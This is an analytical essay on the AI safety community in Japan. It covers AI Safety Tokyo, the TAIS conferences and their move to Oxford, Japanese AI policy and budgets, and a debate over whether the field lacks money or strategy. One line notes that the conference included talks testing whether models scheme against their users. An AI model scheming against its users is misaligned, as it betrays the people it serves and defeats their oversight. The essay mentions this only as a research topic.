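The second conference was much shorter. It ran from noon to five on Saturday, 12 April 2025, in Tokyo Midtown Tower, with 120 seats. An opening talk and two workshops of an hour and three-quarters each replaced the lecture series (Technical AI Safety Conference, *Technical AI Safety (TAIS) Conference 2025*, 2025). Ryota Kanai of Araya and ALIGN led the first workshop, on the "global workspace", the theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an American safety research organisation, led the second, on securing advanced AI. Rogers, by then living in Britain, hosted the event with Noeon's Kaitlan Melone.

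The new format fits what people had asked for in 2024, although one respondent had wanted an extra day or two. Lunch and an evening social for 80 people took up three and three-quarter hours, slightly more than the two workshops together. The programme gives no reason for the change. The organisers may have been acting on the survey, but a single afternoon is also far less work for a volunteer group whose founder has moved abroad.

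At one point the registration page of the Technical AI Safety Conference showed 203 people signed up and a waiting list. It later showed that 169 "went", but the organisers had only 120 seats, so that number probably counts registrations too. Neither figure shows that attendance grew from the 105 people who came in 2024.

After the first conference, the organisers promised to work hard to make the next one attractive to Japanese attendees. Giving half the workshop time to Kanai, a prominent Japanese researcher working on one of the supposedly overlooked subjects, was a step in that direction. But AI Safety Tokyo's events page, *Interested in AI Safety?*, has the 2024 notice in English and Japanese and the 2025 notice only in English.

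Matthew Farr had a poster accepted and was promised up to $1,500 for travel, but the money was approved so late that it no longer covered a flight, and he asked for about $700 more on Manifund. In *Urgent top-up funding to present poster at the Tokyo AI Safety Conference*, he later reported making about five new contacts, strengthening three existing ones, and having four valuable or important conversations about his research. He thought the connections worthwhile, but he did not reach a wide audience or connect with the Tokyo safety scene as much as he would have liked. He is only one person, but he had planned to stay on for a few days to meet local researchers, and the conference should have made it easy for a visitor like him to connect with them.

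### The move to Oxford

TAIS moved from Japan to Oxford for its third conference, held at the Examination Schools on Thursday, 14 May 2026. The venue had room for up to 300 people, including staff and speakers, and online attendance was unlimited. The conference programme lists two partners, Noeon Research and the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, but does not mention AI Safety Tokyo. Rogers moderated one of the two panels. None of the eight announced speakers had a Japanese affiliation.

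The programme also had much more about government. It included a panel on AI governance in the United States, China and the European Union, and a talk on the prospects for cooperation between the West and China, as well as technical talks on subjects such as testing whether models will scheme against their users. No session focused on Japan, which had been much of the reason for holding the first conference.

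Neither the conference's main page nor the second listing by Noeon Research explains the move. Koskinen, the present director of AI Safety Tokyo, thinks it "cuts both ways", because the conference was good enough for Noeon to pitch it in Oxford, but Tokyo lacked the funded organisations to keep it. He wrote this in an appeal for funding, so he has an interest in blaming a lack of it. But his account is supported by Rogers's update from the previous year, which said that another TAIS would depend on collaboration and sponsorship. Rogers also asked potential sponsors for 2026 to write to AI Safety Tokyo, so he evidently still expected the Tokyo group to be involved.

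There are other plausible reasons. Rogers had been back in Britain for more than a year, and Noeon had a British company, which handled the registrations. Half of the announced speakers worked at universities in Oxford, Cambridge or London, so they didn't need a long flight or funding for one. Most people surveyed in 2024 said they would come to another TAIS, but some made it conditional on funding or location, and one named jet lag as the main obstacle. People might have put up with the jet lag if they had expected everybody else in their field to be there, which was the goal of a Schelling conference.

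Oxford may give TAIS a better chance of becoming that kind of conference, and some of the 2024 participants returned in larger roles. Barez, who had shared the poster prize in Tokyo, gave the opening talk, and Kidd's organisation, MATS, was the sponsor. The move was a loss for newcomers in Japan. They could still watch most of the conference online, but because of the eight-hour time difference, Rogers's panel began at 8:15 p.m. in Japan and the last talk finished at 1:45 a.m.

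## What Rogers says the field in Japan needs, and who disagrees

Rogers's views on what the field needs are scattered through the application and the 2025 update that AI Safety Tokyo posted on Manifund. He wrote both to raise money or find helpers, so he explains his reasons only briefly. People who have worked with the same group have reached rather different conclusions.

Rogers hoped to make the group a hub that sent talent from across Asia wherever it was most useful. That could have happened while Japan gained little, because the best place for a promising researcher from Tokyo might be London or San Francisco. By 2025 the group was doing a modest version of this. He reported that it was the first English-language result on Google for "ai safety japan", that researchers passing through Tokyo regularly wrote to it, and that it could introduce them to ALIGN or to a laboratory at the University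 of Tokyo. This is useful, but mostly to people who were coming to Tokyo anyway.

Rogers also thinks the group may be unique among local safety groups in reaching mostly mid-career professionals and academics rather than students and recent graduates. Mid-career people generally have more skills, so each one who changes career can contribute more. He adds that they care more about job security and their medium-term prospects, which makes them harder to persuade to switch. Whether they are a better audience than students depends on whether their larger contributions outweigh their lower chance of switching. Rogers gives no figures for either, and the four highly engaged people he reported from the first year are too few to provide them. Two of those four were still only exploring a move into safety work.

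People are more likely to switch if they have something to switch to, and Rogers's regulars had found few openings in Japan. He therefore asked to hear from academics at Japanese universities who would supervise PhD students on safety topics, and from multinationals interested in safety that had an office in Tokyo. He also appealed to Japanese companies that needed staff to help them comply with AI rules at home or abroad. Compliance work differs from alignment research, but it is steady and paid. The lack of supervisors is harder to fix, because a country that trains few PhDs in a subject will have few people who can supervise new students.

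Rogers qualified his remark that the group was shorter of people's time than of money. He said money can buy time, and that with a full-time employee the group could run bootcamps and retreats or manage research projects. This concedes most of the point, since a group that needs more time from competent people who have jobs can usually pay them for it. His distinction still holds when the money is too little to cover a salary, or when people would not leave their jobs for anything the group could offer.

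### Is Japan "very accelerationist"?

Lastly, Rogers said that attending several events with Japan AISI, the government's AI Safety Institute, had put members of the group in contact with "key decision makers and regulators". He thought this was especially important because Japan is otherwise "very accelerationist", meaning keen to develop and adopt AI faster.

He refers readers to a piece called "ICRES Student Session on Alignment" for the argument, but a search for it found nothing. ICRES is probably the International Conference on Robot Ethics and Standards, which met at Keio University in July 2024. The programme for its industry workshop, *産学連携ワークショップ* (2024), lists ALIGN as a sponsor and ALIGN's Hiroshi Yamakawa on a panel about living alongside AI and robots. It lists no student session, though the main conference may have had one.

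Much in Japanese policy supports the claim. The AI Promotion Act, which parliament passed on 28 May 2025, has no penalties. The organisers of an AI Safety Tokyo seminar on the act described it as treating AI as critical infrastructure for growth, security and innovation. In *Unpacking Japan's AI Policy with Hiroki Habuka*, an interview for the American think tank CSIS, Habuka, a specialist in Japanese AI regulation, named the promotion of AI as the first pillar of the country's policy. Another pillar is "agile" governance, in which officials work out and revise the rules with companies and other interested groups instead of imposing them from above.

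The government is also putting far more money into building AI domestically than into Japan AISI. *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative as SoftBank consortium targets physical AI* (Chen, 2026) reports that the government has committed up to ¥1 trillion (about $6.2 billion) over five years to a domestic model built by a consortium under SoftBank. The first year's share is ¥387.3 billion, about 44 times the ¥8.8 billion (about $56 million) that Japan AISI received in the supplementary budget for fiscal 2025. The ratio alone doesn't show how much the government cares about safety, because large models cost far more to build than to test. But the national ambition is clear from a November 2026 headline, *Japan to Declare Aim to Become AI Nation after U.S., China* (2026).

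The word "very" is harder to defend. Japan was not unusual in wanting more AI with fewer rules. CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* describes a worldwide shift towards lighter regulation, and quotes the United States' July 2025 announcement that it would seek "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" in AI. Japan has also been spending more on safety. Japan AISI's funding rose about 23-fold from ¥380 million in the previous year's supplementary budget. The institute had 31 staff in April 2026, including people who also held other posts. It had a near-term target of 60, and the prime minister had told it to aim for about 200, roughly the size of its British counterpart. In June 2026, six months after adopting its AI plan, the government drafted a revision. According to Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks*, officials wanted to work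 with foreign agencies and AI developers on misuse, such as the cyberattacks that models like Anthropic's Claude Mythos might make possible.

The government's worries about AI are mostly different from those of the people at AI Safety Tokyo. CSIS's *Norms in New Technological Domains* separates "real social risks", such as threats to safety and human rights, from anxiety about future general AI. J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety in terms of fairness, privacy, security, transparency and the reduction of physical, psychological and economic risks. The definition doesn't single out systems that escape human control, though they would be a physical risk. In the year to March 2026, the institute revised Japan's voluntary guidelines for business with the trade ministry, released a free tool for testing AI systems, and published guides to data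 quality and to responding when an AI system fails. It listed building up its own ability to evaluate AI as a future task.

This also affects how useful Rogers's contacts are. Japan AISI studies, tests and drafts standards, but it takes instructions from the Cabinet Office and the ministries and cannot stop a company from releasing a model. Its staff can put a good idea into voluntary guidance for companies. To change the law, AI Safety Tokyo would have to persuade people higher up in government.

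### Abstract and concrete arguments

In 2023 Shoka Kadoi, a member of the group, asked on the forum LessWrong, *How can we promote AI alignment in Japan?* Harold Godsoe, a technology lawyer and fellow member who later led several of the group's seminars, replied that he had a growing hunch that abstract arguments for AI safety would never catch on there. He described an abstract argument as one that goes from the usual premises to a small chance of one very specific disaster, which people must act now to prevent. He thought most Japanese people, and perhaps most people anywhere, would much more easily accept a "contextual" argument, which uses the same premises to conclude that there is a large chance of social disruption and that people urgently need to learn more about it.

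Rowat, an economic theorist at the Rakuten Institute of Technology, agreed. After a weekend of conversations about AI safety, he was struck that nobody he had met had developed or run a system on which lives depended, such as an aircraft or a nuclear plant. He felt this made many of the discussions resemble a "glass bead game", the refined but useless pastime of scholars in Hermann Hesse's novel. He suggested, "perhaps naively", that grounded arguments should do well in Japan because the country is famously averse to risk. His complaint also offers a better reason than general skill for Rogers's preference for mid-career people, since an engineer who has spent fifteen years keeping aircraft in the air knows more about failure than a student does.

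Official language partly supports them. J-AISI says that it "does not limit AI safety to an abstract philosophy" and stresses methods that people can apply. But some Japanese researchers favor very abstract work on AI safety. In a later comment on the same thread, Kadoi described a field called Post-Singularity Symbiosis, which Yamakawa and two colleagues had proposed. It studies how humanity could adapt and survive once superintelligent machines already have the dominant influence in the world. Kadoi thought many people in Japan were asking how such machines and humanity could flourish together. Perhaps people there object less to the abstraction of the Western argument than to its hostility toward the machines.

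Godsoe admitted that his claims needed much more support. He also argued that if the case for existential risk is sound, both kinds of argument should eventually lead to similar action. Whether they do depends on how much warning people get. Gathering information works well for harms that start small, such as fraud or job losses, because officials can learn from each case before the next, but it works badly for a disaster preceded by few smaller ones. A group that used only the contextual argument might therefore persuade its audience to support something other than reducing existential risk.

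Another commenter on the thread wondered whether Japan was worth the effort, since rapid progress was happening in the United States. SoftBank's ¥1 trillion project weakens that objection, though it doesn't put Japan at the frontier.

### Koskinen's case for money

Since Rogers left Japan, AI Safety Tokyo has had a volunteer director, six board members and almost no budget. Rogers wrote in 2025 that Open Philanthropy had mentioned the group on its website as an example of work it would like to fund, but had never funded the group. In August 2026 the director, Koskinen, published an investigation of the whole field's finances in Japan and concluded that its main problem was money. He labels his figures "estimates by an interested party" because he runs one of the organisations that would benefit.

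Koskinen counts the equivalent of 2.5 full-time paid posts in Japan, excluding Japan AISI. He estimates that another $2.1 million would raise this to 44 in 2027, most of them for researchers. The largest group, Shiba AI Lab, has about 35 researchers who have presented work at leading machine-learning conferences, but almost no budget. Koskinen calls the $2.1 million a funding gap, meaning the difference between what the groups expect to have and what they would ideally spend, so it reflects their ambitions as well as their needs. He puts the bare minimum needed to clear all the groups' operational bottlenecks at $426,000.

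The $2.1 million looks a little low for 41.5 extra posts. It comes to about $51,000 per post, but Koskinen puts the cost of employing a mid-career researcher in Japan at $60,000, including a $40,000 salary and $20,000 in taxes, insurance and administration. The money would be enough if many of the posts are junior or if the groups' existing income covers some of the cost. At $60,000 each, the posts would cost about $2.5 million, which is still within the range he thinks the plan could use well. He calculates that even at $60,000, a mid-career safety researcher in Japan costs about half as much as an entry-level one in the United States.

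Koskinen's best evidence that money matters is that about a dozen of his contacts left the field after finding that they could not get funding. They had come from abroad and done independent safety research for six months, and some had already been through selective training programmes. He has spoken to about a third of the community and guesses that the true number of such departures is two to four times as high. People close to him submitted 20 to 25 grant applications in 2026, and only tiny ones for venue fees succeeded.

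Koskinen allows that a run of rejections could mean either that funders overlook Japan or that they have read the plans and found them weak. He says a Western grant can take 50 to 200 hours of work, that some people don't know foreign funding exists, and that visa, tax or banking problems prevent others from accepting it. He also says that some plans are not clear enough. He proposes a Japanese non-profit that would raise money abroad and pass it on. If 20 people each apply to five funders, they write 100 applications. If each applies once to the non-profit, and it applies to the five funders, the total is 25. This would save time, but one bad application by the non-profit could leave all 20 people without funding, and a few insiders would be judging the work of people they know.

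Koskinen is pessimistic about getting money from Japan AISI, the obvious local source, even though $2.1 million is less than 4% of its $56 million. He reports that the institute has no grant programme, and that government money for outside safety research goes through schemes designed for companies and consortia. He blames busy leaders who also hold executive jobs at technology companies, heavy paperwork for any payment, and ministries whose main aim is to attract investment in AI. He does credit the institute with making Japan a neutral party in international discussions of AI safety.

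Payroll can only be a small part of the institute's budget, since 31 staff at Koskinen's figure of $60,000 each would cost under $2 million a year. Much of the rest presumably goes to contracts, which a volunteer study group could not bid for.

### A strategy before the money

Koskinen's main critic, a research engineer in Tokyo whose contact address gives the name Ajay, works for a company that did win such a contract. The company is building an environment where Japan AISI and the Cabinet Office can evaluate the most advanced models. Ajay's reply to Koskinen, *AI safety in Japan has deeper problems than capital*, gives his personal views. He also has ties to work that Koskinen lists as short of money, because he does research with Shiba AI Lab and teaches a technical safety course in Tokyo.

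Ajay accepts that Japan has a funding problem, but thinks money "won't change anything at all" in a country without a field strategy. Such a strategy means choosing a research niche that suits the country and answers a need its government recognises, defending it with real research and public debate, and changing it when the technology changes. He argues that no country in the region can match American salaries, so talented people will come only for an ambitious problem and a clear career path. He asks Koskinen and his colleagues to work out what Japan is uniquely suited to do before they ask for funds.

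His main example is Singapore, which has concentrated on verifying that AI systems behave as their makers say. A safety hub there built a prototype verification tool, and a project that grew out of the hub audited a Chinese model, DeepSeek v4 Pro. In July 2026 Singapore updated its research priorities, and at the end of the month the American organisation FAR.AI opened its first foreign office there. Ajay calls this a major win, "causal or not". Also in July, Safe AI Philippines advised a congressional working group on an AI law. It proposed creating an institute for technical audits and protecting whistleblowers at companies that use AI. Ajay saw no comparable public role for Japan AISI, and noted that its staff were missing from the panels where their foreign counterparts debated.

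These examples show a clear focus can go with influence, but Ajay doesn't say what either effort cost or who paid. In Singapore, the government itself had set priorities and backed testing, which a volunteer group in Tokyo can't do. The Philippine case is closer to AI Safety Tokyo's position and suggests that a small group can get legislators to listen if it brings specific proposals. Neither case shows that money is useless without a strategy. Somebody has to spend months writing the strategy and explaining it to officials. Koskinen says nobody he knows will do that in Tokyo as a volunteer, though some would if he could pay them.

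### Different stages and real disagreements

Rogers and Koskinen seem to contradict each other about time and money largely because they were describing different stages of growth. Rogers wrote in 2025 about one group with a monthly seminar for seven people, where another keen organiser would have helped more than a small grant. Koskinen wrote a year later about a field with around 100 volunteers, allowing for some double counting, and about 80 events a year. Many of those volunteers already do research in their spare time and could do more if someone paid them. Rogers's remark about hiring a full-time employee already points towards Koskinen's position.

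Rogers and Koskinen differ more seriously over what a hub is for. Rogers wanted to find people and send them where they would be most useful, while Koskinen counts it as a loss when trained people leave. Koskinen also thinks Japan could become Asia's largest safety hub, though Singapore is far ahead if Ajay is right. Koskinen says dozens of people in the field would rather live and work in Japan than in London or the United States if they could see a realistic way to get funding.

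Pay is another difficulty. The study group's early members included staff from Google and Amazon, mid-career professionals of the kind Rogers most wanted to move into the field. A $40,000 salary with funding for a year or so is unlikely to attract many of them. It might well be enough for a young researcher who has just finished a training programme and wants to stay in Japan, so Koskinen's plan would probably build a younger field than Rogers had in mind.

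The safety of AI in factories and robots may be the niche Ajay calls for. It would suit the government, which wants its new model to strengthen manufacturing, and Rowat, who wanted to hear from people who run dangerous machinery. It would also give mid-career engineers a reason to take part. None of these sources proposes it, and it might turn out to have little to do with controlling a superintelligent system. On Koskinen's figures, a funder could pay two people about $120,000 in total to spend a year finding out, before deciding whether to pay for the other forty.
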